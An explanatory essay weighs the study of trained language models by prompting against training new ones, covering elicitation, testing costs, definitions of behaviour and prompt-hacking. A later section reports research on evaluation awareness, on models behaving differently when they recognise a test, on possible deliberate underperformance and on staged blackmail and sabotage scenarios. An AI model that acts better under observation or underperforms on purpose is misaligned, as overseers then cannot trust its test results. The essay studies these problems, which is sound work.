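# Exploring What Language Models Can and Cannot Do, Compared With Training New Ones

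## What exploring a model involves, and what it costs next to training one

A language model is a computer program that continues text, for example by answering a question or extending a story. A few companies build the most capable models, and millions of people use them. Some of these users study the finished models by trying things on them, recording what works and what fails, and publishing the results. Researchers disagree about how valuable this is compared with building new models. Some consider it research in its own right, some think it is trivial or too unreliable to build on, and some believe that nobody can understand a model without training models.

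Exploration here means trying varied inputs on a trained model to learn what it can do, cannot do and tends to do. Documentation is a written record of a finding that lets other people check it. The developer is the organisation that trained the model and controls its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output), training data and logs. An outsider is anyone who studies a model they did not train, whether an academic, a nonprofit evaluator or an ordinary user.

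### How a model acquires abilities nobody specified

Developers usually make a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and an algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, to make the token that actually followed more probable. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, reports that models are usually pretrained on 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens and have 100 million to 500 billion parameters.

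In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers tune the model on written examples of good answers. They often then use reinforcement learning, where the reward is a score that predicts which response people would prefer. Post-training makes the model mostly answer questions, whereas before it might have continued a question with anything that could follow it on a web page, including more questions.

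Language models are trained only to predict the next token, but text is full of regularities, and a model that learns them predicts better. In the sentence "The girl who had three dogs plays accordion", for example, the verb has to agree with "girl", five words back, rather than with "dogs", the word just before it. Chang and Bergen report that models generally give the grammatical verb the higher probability, though no developer programmed the rule. Translation, arithmetic and writing code can arise in the same way, to the extent that the training text contains examples of them. A developer therefore finishes training without a complete list of what the model can do, and someone has to examine the model to find out.

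Exploring a model starts with a prompt, the text the model responds to. The same prompt can produce different outputs because the model gives only probabilities for the next token, and the software around it uses them to draw one token at a time. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. Temperature T replaces each token's probability p with p^(1/T), then rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, two candidates at 60 and 40 per cent become roughly 69 and 31 per cent, and at zero the software always picks the likelier one. A commenter on the forum post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that if the likeliest continuation of a prompt is wrong, a test at temperature zero will repeat the wrong answer every time, even where drawing several answers at a higher temperature and ranking them would almost always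 find the right one.

### One exploration, from hunch to record

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, ran a small test of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A user called rictic had circulated a prompt that got GPT-3 to answer sensible questions and reply "Yo be real" to nonsense. Davis suspected that the model would dismiss some meaningful questions in the same way. He wrote his own version of the prompt, which also allowed the answer "I don't know" and included three extra examples to help the model. He published every question he ran with it to avoid any suspicion that he had selected only the model's failures.

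GPT-3 replied "Yo be real" to three meaningful questions and "I don't know" to nine others that Davis judged answerable, five of them quite easy. He then ran part of the set again with rictic's exact wording. GPT-3 again replied "Yo be real" to the same questions, but it gave wrong answers where it had said "I don't know", since rictic's prompt never suggested not knowing as an option. Two prompts are still few, and a third might have done better because the model is so sensitive to phrasing.

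Anyone repeating the exercise today would add repeated samples and a comparison model. Asking the model each question twenty times shows whether an answer is typical or a chance result of sampling. Asking another model the same questions helps to locate the cause of a failure. If both models fail, the question may be a bad one, but if only one fails, the weakness is more likely in that model. The final step is to write up the result with the prompts, the settings and all the outputs, good and bad, so that someone else can rerun the test.

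Researchers call work like this a behavioural study, or black-box study, because its conclusions are based only on a model's inputs and outputs. In a controlled training experiment, researchers instead train models that differ in one chosen respect, to see what that difference causes. Davis's method could show that GPT-3 dismissed meaningful questions, but not what in the training was responsible.

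### Why a success weighs more than a failure

A capability is something a model can do when asked in at least one reasonable way. A limitation is something it reliably fails at across reasonable ways of asking. The definitions are deliberately asymmetric because one clear example is enough to establish a capability, while a claim of limitation covers every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has tried.

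The early blog post *GPT-3* makes the point bluntly: a failed task proves only that the prompt did not work. To show how much can hang on phrasing, the post takes four slightly different prompts for the beginning of a story and runs each of them five times. Getting a model to show an ability it has, through prompts, tools or repeated attempts and without retraining, goes by the name of elicitation. (Asking for the intermediate steps before the answer, known as chain-of-thought prompting, is the famous case.)

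Repeating a prompt that failed reduces the doubt about the failure but does not remove it. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its tries, the chance that n independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^n. After twenty failures in a row, the success rate could therefore still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. This bound applies only to the prompt tested, and the model may respond quite differently to another wording.

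A single test run can understate what a strong model can do, as a recent mathematics benchmark shows. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The research organisation Epoch AI built this one from 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Five models each got one attempt per problem. Only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any, and it solved two. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and changes to the harness, which is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and repeated attempts. Astra solved three more problems, two of them in only one attempt out of three. Each new solution cost more than the $300 that the official run allowed.

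These successes are unusually strong evidence of what the model can do. Nobody knew a solution to any of the problems as of August 2026, so a model trained on earlier data could not have copied one, and a program checked each proof in Lean, a language for machine-verifiable mathematics. Many apparent successes are weaker evidence because the answer was in the training data, the prompt revealed it, or the model guessed correctly.

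The failures are much harder to interpret. A model had to find a proof and also write it in Lean, and Epoch AI warns that writing it in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős question, the unit distance conjecture, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines of code in Lean. If a model ran out of money, the score doesn't show whether it lacked the idea or had the idea but no budget left to formalise it.

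Some untried prompt always remains, so an enthusiast could explain away any failure by blaming the prompt. The word "reasonable" in the definition is meant to prevent this, but it is vague. In practice, a claimed limitation becomes more credible when people have tried hard, and in many different ways, to overturn it and failed.

### What asking costs, and what training costs

Exploring a model can be free. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists a chat plan at $0, with limited usage, and a Pro plan at $20 a month. Systematic work usually goes through an API, an interface that lets a program send thousands of prompts. The model's developer charges for API use by the token. The table shows the cost of 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, with answers of the same length, at the November 2026 list prices in Anthropic's *Pricing*. The last column is for jobs that can wait, which Anthropic processes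 in batches at half price.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | 1,000 prompts and answers | Same, in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $48 | $24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $24 | $12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $12 | $6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.60 | $0.30 |

A modern version of Davis's test would cost even less. Asking 25 questions in three wordings, with 20 samples of each wording, takes 1,500 calls per model. At 200 tokens per prompt and 50 per answer, the calls would cost $2.70 on Opus 5.5 and about seven cents on Haiku 5.5, the comparison model, so most of the expense would be the researcher's afternoon of work.

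Hard tasks cost more to test, because a model works on them for a long time and produces far more text than anyone reads. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Carl Franzen (2026) cites figures from Anthropic's own documentation for FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project. Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at its High effort setting. At the maximum setting it averaged $44.70 and scored lower than at a cheaper setting. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable, but it needed $12.82 per task to score nearly as high as Fable did at $6.72. For long tasks, the price per token is therefore a poor guide to what a finding will cost.

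Running a whole benchmark multiplies these costs. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* calculates from token use and prices that one standard suite of tests cost $859 for GPT-5.1, $1,201 for Gemini 3 Pro and $1,498 for Claude Opus 4.5, all models of late 2025. The Erdős benchmark costs even more. Epoch AI capped each attempt at $300 and 72 hours of working time, which came to roughly $20,000 for Astra's official run. All the attempts with Astra together cost more than $220,000, which few hobbyists or university departments could pay for five theorems.

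Developers spend far more. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its stock-market filing of 26 October, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much as all of Epoch AI's Astra attempts cost in a little under ten minutes. But the filing's totals can't be used to work out the cost of training any one model, because they combine training with research and the company's own use of Claude, and Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split.

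A common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of the operations in a pretraining run: six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If a rented processor sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour (both round assumptions), a run at the bottom of Chang and Bergen's ranges, with 100 million parameters and 5 billion tokens, takes 3 × 10^18 operations, or about two processor-hours, and costs about $4. A run at the top, with 500 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, takes 4.5 × 10^24 operations, or about three million processor-hours, and costs about $6 million. These estimates exclude staff, data, failed runs and post-training, and the top of a 2023 range may be well below the scale of a 2026 frontier model.

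A single attempt at an Erdős problem with an existing model can cost more than training a tiny research model, although exploration is usually considered cheaper than training. But nobody expects a tiny model to solve such a problem. A researcher who wants to study the abilities of the strongest systems has to use a model that somebody else paid for. Chang and Bergen noted in 2023 that most researchers in the field build on existing models, while industry laboratories do most of the pretraining. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, reduce this dependence somewhat because outsiders can run them and keep the same version.

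### Whether exploration matters, and whether outsiders do

The value of exploring a model is separate from the value of having outsiders do it, though people often argue about the two together. Developers also explore their models, and they can start months before anyone else sees them, with access to the logs and training data. Outsiders would be redundant if developers did all of the exploration well, even if exploration were immensely valuable. But if developers did it carelessly or kept the results to themselves, outsiders could matter a good deal, even though each of their findings was modest.

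The two questions have different answers for the Erdős problems. Mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. A count of solved problems would therefore give OpenAI, as the developer, much of the credit. However, Epoch AI had complained in September that companies disclosed little about the experiments behind their best results, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the paper behind the benchmark, argues that such demonstrations fall short of a systematic study. Epoch AI published its code, budget and failures, so it could report a success rate of about 3 per cent on a list fixed in advance, at $300 a problem. A collection of successful proofs can't provide such a rate because it leaves out the failed attempts.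 Although Epoch AI is an outside organisation, its best result also depended on the developer, because it tested a version of Astra that had not been released.

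## The case that exploring models is research in its own right

People who defend exploration as research often compare it with psychology. Psychologists can learn a good deal about memory or reasoning by giving people tasks and watching what they do, without examining their brains. By 2022, AI researchers were already comparing interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to neuroscience. In *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* (2022), Buck Shlegeris, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted more people to do the equivalent of psychology and work out how models operate "just by looking at their behavior".

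### Learning a model by using it

Shlegeris proposed four activities. The first is to spend a lot of time with the models, writing text with their help and learning their quirks and the gaps in their knowledge. The second is to run specific experiments, preferably on models of many sizes, such as checking whether a model correctly completes "Grass is green, egg yolk is". The third is to alter a text and watch how the model's predictions change, which can expose a shortcut. Suppose a model predicts a five-star rating for "I was promised a masterpiece and left after twenty minutes". If replacing "masterpiece" with "film" drops the prediction to one star, the original prediction probably depended on that single word. The fourth is to look for natural-looking text that makes the model do something very strange.

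Shlegeris expected these skills to help safety research. He was studying the internals of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, and found this much easier when he had good ideas for behaviours to explain. Redwood would have liked an outsider's advice on prompts for one of its projects. People who know models well could also set up demonstrations in which a model shows an early form of deception or power-seeking, or find inputs that lead a model to misbehave, which developers could use to train the misbehaviour out. Shlegeris thought the work would suit analytically strong people who love language but not mathematics or computer science, and he said he would consider paying some of them to do it for a few months.

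Most of these uses serve other people's research. Shlegeris called the plan "weird but good", and he would not have relied on it alone to stop AI systems from deceiving people. His post supports the claim that exploration is a skill worth having, which is weaker than the claim that exploration produces knowledge of its own.

The skill also needs a test, since someone can chat with a model for months and gain little more than anecdotes and confidence. A commenter called William_S suggested testing it with predictions. An investigator could predict which tasks a model can do in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, or whether models will reach a given score on one task before they reach a given score on another. The investigator could also predict what percentage of a model's answers to a prompt will have some property, then generate many answers and count.

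The counting version takes little effort and is fairly decisive. If the guess is 70 per cent and the investigator draws 200 answers, chance alone will rarely move the result by more than about six points, so a result of 50 per cent means the guess was clearly wrong. Shlegeris found the suggestions reasonable but perhaps too hard and high-level for his purposes. He wanted to know, for example, how much less reliably a model repeats a name from 100 tokens back than one from 50.

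### A model that nobody can retrain

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) go further in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, arguing that researchers should establish what models do before trying to explain how or why. The journal version (2025) keeps this aim. They begin with an imaginary model, the Newformer, which an industry laboratory releases to the public. It outperforms existing models on the vast majority of benchmarks. Its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns a prompt into an output, is completely different from the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. The training data is public, but training costs so much that nobody, including the laboratory, can afford to repeat it. Smaller versions don't perform as well or show the same interesting behaviour.

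Researchers would have access to the Newformer, but few of their usual tools would work on it. Many methods for studying Transformers examine attention, the step in which the model weighs earlier tokens against each other, and the Newformer has no attention. Researchers also couldn't run controlled training experiments. They could still study the Newformer's behavior. For example, they could test whether it repeats phrases more often than its training text, as Transformers do, whether it needs fewer worked examples in the prompt than Transformers do to perform at its best, and whether it tends to copy a sentence exactly when asked to paraphrase it.

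A milder version of this has already happened. Before Transformers, researchers built language models from recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory. Researchers learned to plot the gates that control this memory, but Transformers have no such gates, so the method was no use for them. Holtzman and colleagues complain that the field moved on without ever working out which behaviours the older models could and could not capture. Behavioural tests are easier to reuse. In 2017 Belinkov and Bisk showed that spelling mistakes easily disrupt translation systems, and anyone can run the same test on a system of any design.

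However, researchers can reuse a test on a new model but can't assume they will get the same result. If one model has trouble with misspellings, the next may handle them perfectly. The thought experiment is also persuasive partly because it assumes that smaller Newformers don't behave like the large one. If they did, researchers could train dozens of them cheaply and find out what causes their behavior.

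Holtzman and colleagues want the study of behaviour to guide work on a model's internals, and give a good example. Researchers noticed that Transformers could copy material from earlier in a text, such as an unfamiliar name. Others looked for the cause and found attention heads, small components of the model, that do the copying. This led them to induction heads, which copy more abstract patterns and appear to let a model pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

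Researchers who start with a model's internals can misread what they find. Several groups found that the vectors a model uses to represent words point in a narrow range of directions, took this for a defect and tried to correct it. Later work suggested that the narrow range may be harmless or even helpful. Holtzman and colleagues argue that even if every company released all its models, researchers still couldn't explain how ChatGPT writes a short story, because they have no satisfactory account of how anyone writes one.

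### What a benchmark score leaves out

Holtzman and colleagues consider benchmarks the best way to compare results across laboratories, but point out that people write them for abilities they have already thought of. They imagine a new model that can hide complex coded messages in its answers while it does other work. There would probably be no benchmark for this when the model came out, so someone would have to notice the ability before anyone could write a test for it. When two benchmark scores that should be similar are far apart, researchers know where to look, but they still have to read the outputs to find the reason.

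We also learn little from a score about how a model reached its answers. To summarise a news article, a model has to copy names it has never seen, but a summarisation score doesn't show whether or how it copied them. Sometimes the score rewards the wrong thing. Standard measures of image captioning favoured systems that mentioned objects missing from the picture, because this brought their wording closer to the reference captions. In another well-known test, systems had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, but they could do this after seeing only the second sentence.

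Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark is a partial exception, since it led to new proofs. But Epoch AI designed it to look for proofs, and readers can't tell from the number of problems solved what strategy Astra used or where else that strategy would work.

### A behaviour as a rule that predicts the output

"Behaviour" is a loose word, so Holtzman and colleagues give it a definition. A model M takes a prompt from the set of possible prompts X, together with some randomness R, and produces an output in Y. A behaviour B is a rule that takes only the prompt and predicts some feature F of the output, such as whether the model will get stuck repeating the same words:

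M: X × R → Y  
B: X → F

They value a rule by how much information it gives about the output. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The formula subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the rule's prediction is known from the uncertainty at the start, where H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

I(M(X, R); B(X)) = H(M(X, R)) − H(M(X, R) | B(X))

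Suppose half of a model's outputs end in a repetition loop. Whether the next one will loop is then a coin toss, and finding out supplies 1 bit. Now suppose an investigator discovers a rule, perhaps that prompts ending in a list lead to loops, and it is right 90 per cent of the time whichever way it predicts. The uncertainty left over is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the rule supplies 0.53. A rule that is right nine times in ten therefore removes only a little over half of the uncertainty about loops. (It may also help to predict other features of the output, so 0.53 bits is the least it supplies about the output as a whole.)

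Accuracy alone can be misleading. If only one output in a hundred looped, the rule "this model never loops" would be right 99 per cent of the time, but it would not help predict which prompts cause looping because it makes the same prediction for every prompt. William_S's forecasts would have the same weakness if an investigator chose only safe ones.

By this measure, the most informative rule for a model without randomness is a copy of the model itself, which explains nothing. Holtzman and colleagues therefore charge for complexity. They look for the rule that minimises

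|C(B)| + α H(M(X, R) | B(X))

where |C(B)| is the length of the rule's description in bits and α sets how much the remaining uncertainty counts. They suggest a larger α where there are many outputs to explain. Suppose a short rule takes 100 bits to write down and leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per output, while a long one takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.20. If α is the number of outputs, the long rule earns back its extra length only after about 3,300 of them.

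The definition is more useful as a standard than as a procedure, because the entropy of every text a model might write is hard to estimate. For a single yes-or-no feature, an investigator can get a decent estimate from a few hundred samples, but it holds only for the kind of prompts sampled. A rule that works well on ordinary English questions may fail on gibberish or on questions that look like an exam.

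### Prompt science and prompt engineering

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, a position paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Holtzman and Tan (2025) ask why so many researchers look down on this kind of work. Part of their answer is that people confuse prompt engineering with prompt science. Prompt engineering is the search for the prompt that gets the best result from a particular model on a particular task, and the engineer need not know why it works. Prompt science uses prompts to discover and confirm regularities in what models produce. It includes exploratory prompting, where a researcher tries new prompts to see what happens, and prompting studies, where a researcher varies prompts systematically to test a hypothesis.

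The same prompt can serve engineering or science. An engineer who finds that "let's think step by step" improves a product can simply keep the phrase. A scientist might claim that the phrase raises accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, which lets other people test the claim and perhaps refute it. Davis's small test of GPT-3 counts as prompt science by this standard, because he was checking a hunch that the answers could have shown to be wrong.

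Holtzman and Tan write that prompting "is behavioral science", and like Shlegeris, they want it to work alongside interpretability, the study of a model's internals. They borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what a system does and why, what procedure it follows, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. Prompting is best at showing what a model does and interpretability at showing how its parts do it, while either can provide evidence about the procedure.

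McCoy and colleagues asked a model to work with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on. The model could use shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did far worse with others. The researchers used only prompts, yet the result suggests what the model had picked up from its training data. Nanda and colleagues took apart a small Transformer that did clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, and found that it turned addition into rotation around a circle. They would hardly have discovered this by asking it for more sums. But their model was small and had learned a single task, whereas the one in the cipher study was large and general-purpose. The work on copying shows that prompting models and taking them apart can complement each other in practice, but researchers can't yet take apart a frontier model as thoroughly as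 Nanda's group took apart theirs.

### Whether a model behaves the same in a test

Psychologists have to allow for people acting differently because they are being watched. Both papers treat freedom from this problem as an advantage of studying models. Holtzman and Tan say flatly that "LLMs do not suffer from observer effects". Holtzman and colleagues make the more careful claim that a model doesn't distinguish between the same input sent for different reasons, and they contrast this with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve problems but was reading its audience. They also warn of "tells", traces in the wording of a prompt that give the model information the experimenter didn't mean to provide.

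A model assigns the same probabilities to its possible outputs whenever the weights, settings and complete prompt are the same, regardless of who sends the prompt or why. But test prompts are seldom identical to what people write in ordinary use, and a model can detect the difference and may respond differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, a term that implies nothing about consciousness.

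In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, described an experimental OpenAI training run in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. During the run, the rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then found a different pattern in three Claude models. Anthropic published those results in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, the testing report released with the model in February 2026.

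| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test without prompting | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies a single conversation as a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks out the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests much less often than the older models but was better at recognising them, so a model that rarely mentions tests may still recognise them. The comparison of two conversations is the easiest of the three results to interpret, because guessing would score 50 per cent. The institute's summary gives no false-alarm rate for single conversations, and false alarms do happen. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) found that the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B raised the possibility of an evaluation in 9.5 per cent of real user chats and in 7.5 per cent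 of cases on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests.

Smaller models show a similar gap between internal signals and stated awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) searched six open-weight models for an internal signal that separates test prompts from real ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the signal at each model's best layer ranked them correctly more than 70 per cent of the time. Yet on a test of honesty, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness of being tested. In the two models whose training stages they could compare, the signal was present after pretraining and grew stronger with later training. Pretraining alone can evidently produce the signal, so developers may find it hard to remove.

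Whether a model recognises a test matters to a behavioural study only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the work by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that adding or removing thoughts about evaluation in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. They also cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who made similar changes to the reasoning of open-weight models and saw at most small effects on the answers.

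Anthropic tried suppressing Opus 4.6's recognition that it was being tested. It compared the model's internal activity on prompts that described a test with its activity on prompts that described a conversation, then reduced that difference while the model worked. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more often with misuse and harmful instructions. Misaligned behaviour stayed near zero in staged scenarios involving blackmail, framing someone for a crime and sabotaging research. That is only partly reassuring, because signs of recognition remained fairly common in the blackmail scenario. Anthropic also offers a more innocent explanation for the rise, which is that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. If so, the model would be just as suspicious of real attempts at misuse.

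Suppose a model recognises a fraction a of tests, behaves perfectly in those, and behaves in the rest as it does in ordinary use. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then 1 − a times the true rate. If the measured rate is 5 per cent, the true rate is about 6.3 per cent when the model recognises 20.6 per cent of tests, and about 9.2 per cent when it recognises 45.5 per cent. An error of that size is serious, but the finding is still usable. If the model recognises nearly every test, the investigator learns almost nothing from the result. For a similar reason, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6. It saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model talked about evaluation too often for Apollo to rely on them.

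Test recognition weakens evidence about a model's abilities less than evidence about its tendencies. A model that proves a theorem has shown that it can prove it, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure could in principle be deliberate, but when Anthropic suppressed signs of test recognition in Opus 4.6, the model's scores on two sets of practical biology questions did not change significantly. Anthropic still warns that its checks could miss subtle, unstated underperformance. Exploration therefore keeps most of its value for finding out what models can do. Claims that a model would never deceive or never help a criminal need stronger safeguards against test recognition, because they assume that good behaviour in a test carries over to ordinary use.

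Investigators can reduce the problem while still using behavioural methods. One way is to use prompts from real work. Anthropic reran 9,000 requests that its staff had sent to its coding tool, this time with Opus 4.6, and found no sabotage. Another way is to flag outputs that mention a test and see whether the result holds without them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) used this check on 15 models when comparing cues in a user's message with cues in a tool's output. For 11 of the models, fewer than 5 per cent of outputs were flagged in every condition, and removing the flagged outputs never shrank the difference between the two kinds of cue by more than 0.002. The check can't catch a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

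Examining a model's internals isn't yet a reliable way to tell whether it recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign, §, in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then used three families of interpretability methods to predict from the model's internal activity when the sign would appear, and none consistently did better than chance. The sign is an imperfect label, because without extra instructions the trained model never printed it on the harmful requests in the benchmark HarmBench, although the original model had mentioned an evaluation on 14 per cent of them. One of the methods was the activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Anthropic used a differently trained oracle to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognised the blackmail test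 without mentioning it, so that estimate needs some caution too.

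## The case that exploration is trivial or unreliable

The bluntest complaint about exploration is that anyone can type a prompt, so the work takes no skill and builds nothing. Holtzman and Tan report a belief that prompting is "trivial", but no prominent researcher seems to have defended that broad claim in print. Most published objections are narrower, such as that results change with a prompt's wording or that commercial models are kept secret.

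### Whether the work takes any skill

Ed Hovy, a senior computational linguist, came close to calling exploration trivial during a panel at the field's main conference in 2025. According to Friedrich's *Conference Report ACL 2025* (2025), he said papers that merely try models on a task and announce what they can do are like popcorn, which satisfies the reader for ten minutes and then leaves them empty again. He wanted more work on how models operate internally, so that researchers could fix their misbehaviour. This is a second-hand account of a spoken remark, and Friedrich adds that Hovy later agreed, if she understood him correctly, that building systems with language models was still worthwhile.

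Friedrich partly agrees with him. She thinks it makes sense to study where models succeed and fail, and essential to test them before real-world use, but she complains that each new generation of models makes the popcorn papers obsolete. She hopes that one of her own papers is an exception. It found that models were reasonably good at predicting effects from causes but much worse at reasoning back from evidence, including cases where one explanation makes another less likely. For example, if the grass is wet and you learn that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less probable. The paper also presented a system that translates such problems into a logic program, which can solve them in either direction.

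Analytics India Magazine reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, told students at a Paris technology conference not to work on language models because "there's nothing you can bring to the table". He was addressing students who wanted to build the next generation of AI systems, and his reason was that large companies control the field. In an interview for Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, he again pointed to the company teams' enormous resources. Some of the people who disagreed, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneer LeCun to next-gen AI builders*, replied that there was still much to learn about prompting and about jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its safety restrictions. LeCun's argument is much weaker against exploring models than against building them, because most exploration needs so little computing power.

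Prompts are easy to type, but choosing which ones to compare takes some thought. Holtzman and Tan describe a well-known exploratory study by Bubeck and colleagues, which suggested that an early GPT-4 had several new abilities, such as writing a small 3D game from scratch. McCoy and colleagues then showed that some of the impressive abilities didn't generalise as one might hope. They thought to test a shift cipher in both directions, for example, and found that the model could decode a message but had trouble encoding one.

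Some of the low regard for exploration comes from what computer scientists expect research to look like. In a 2022 essay for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati wrote that the study of large trained models was becoming a kind of natural science, "even if an ersatz one". Researchers observe what the models seem able to do, remove some components, and work out rules of thumb for getting good performance. Engineers don't usually work like this. Kambhampati writes that a civil engineer would not celebrate finding that a bridge did something it wasn't designed to do.

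Kambhampati is uneasy about the change because computer scientists have long aimed for programs that are correct by construction, and he thinks large models are unlikely to come with provable guarantees of accuracy or fairness. He recalls that the Turing Award winner Leslie Lamport warned in 2003 that basing computing on biology rather than logic would lead to a world of homeopathy and faith healing. But Kambhampati also compares the aims of the new work to those of biology, which also proceeds without proofs, and points out that researchers can intervene in a model far more precisely than in a living thing.

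Holtzman and Tan answer the complaint about missing mathematics by pointing to plant breeders, who bred systematically for the traits they wanted long before anyone understood genetics. They also blame a culture in which researchers expect a serious contribution to involve training a new model, and so confuse prestige with scientific value. As evidence, they list celebrated discoveries that came from prompting, but a list of successes can't show how much of the other work led anywhere.

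The charge of triviality doesn't hold for exploration in general. Hovy's version is a fair criticism of a paper that reports a success or failure without giving any idea where else to expect it. Holtzman and Tan admit that many people don't use prompting rigorously, since the barrier to entry is so low, but that is no argument against those who use it rigorously.

### Searching for the wording that works

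When Davis changed the wording of his prompt, some of GPT-3's answers went from "I don't know" to wrong. Meredith Ringel Morris (2024), a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, fears that this kind of sensitivity is damaging AI research. In *Prompting Considered Harmful*, she compares the problem to p-hacking, where scientists try different analyses until one looks statistically significant. Her term "prompt-hacking" includes trying dozens or even hundreds of prompts without reporting the failures. It also includes not checking whether small changes to a successful prompt alter the result, or whether the prompt works on other models and on repeated runs. Researchers may do any of this without realising it.

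Trying many prompts and reporting only the best can make a model that is guessing look capable. Suppose a model guesses at random on 100 yes-or-no questions. With one wording, it gets 59 or more right only about 4 per cent of the time. If a researcher tries 20 wordings, the chance that at least one reaches 59 is about 60 per cent. A paper that reports only a wording that did will seem to have found a prompt that works, but on 100 new questions the score will probably fall to around 50.

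Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, coined the term PARKing for adjusting prompts until they give a known outcome. Their advice for most data analysis is "just don't do it". Holtzman and Tan list them among the critics of prompting, but Kosch and Feger object to researchers using a language model as a tool for analysing other data. Suppose a researcher asks a model to sort 500 interview comments into positive and negative, and rewrites the prompt until the totals fit the hypothesis. The comments haven't changed, so the rewriting has only corrupted the measurement. When the researcher is studying the model, a change in its answers is information about the model, as long as the researcher reports all the wordings.

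Some evidence supports Morris's worry. In *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*, Vaugrante and colleagues (2025) tested several popular techniques on reasoning questions they had checked by hand. One technique, ExpertPrompting, has the model answer in the role of an expert. They found almost no statistically significant differences between the techniques and point to methodological weaknesses in the earlier research. This suggests that readers should distrust claims that a particular phrase greatly improves a model's answers until somebody else has tested them, though it doesn't prove that anyone searched for a prompt that made their results look better. The replication was itself a prompting study, so researchers can use the same method to correct mistakes in earlier prompting research.

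The result is compatible with *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), which found that small changes in prompting and scoring could produce very different results from the same model. Changing the wording may turn a right answer into a wrong one on some questions and do the opposite on others, so that no wording is better on average.

Holtzman and Tan think the worry about prompt-hacking rests on a category error. A model alone gives only probabilities, so nobody can evaluate it without a prompt and a method of choosing tokens. If a better prompt gets better results, they argue, the model can do the task with that prompt. They compare this to a program's speed, which depends on the hardware that runs it. They say the real problem is too little optimisation of prompts.

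They are right about capabilities, because one reasonable prompt that works is enough to show that a model can do something. A researcher may search as long as they like for that prompt, provided they then confirm the result on new questions. But this doesn't answer Morris's complaint about unreported failures, and it doesn't support claims about what a model tends to do. Someone who needs 200 attempts to get a racist answer out of a model has shown that the model can give one, but not that it typically does.

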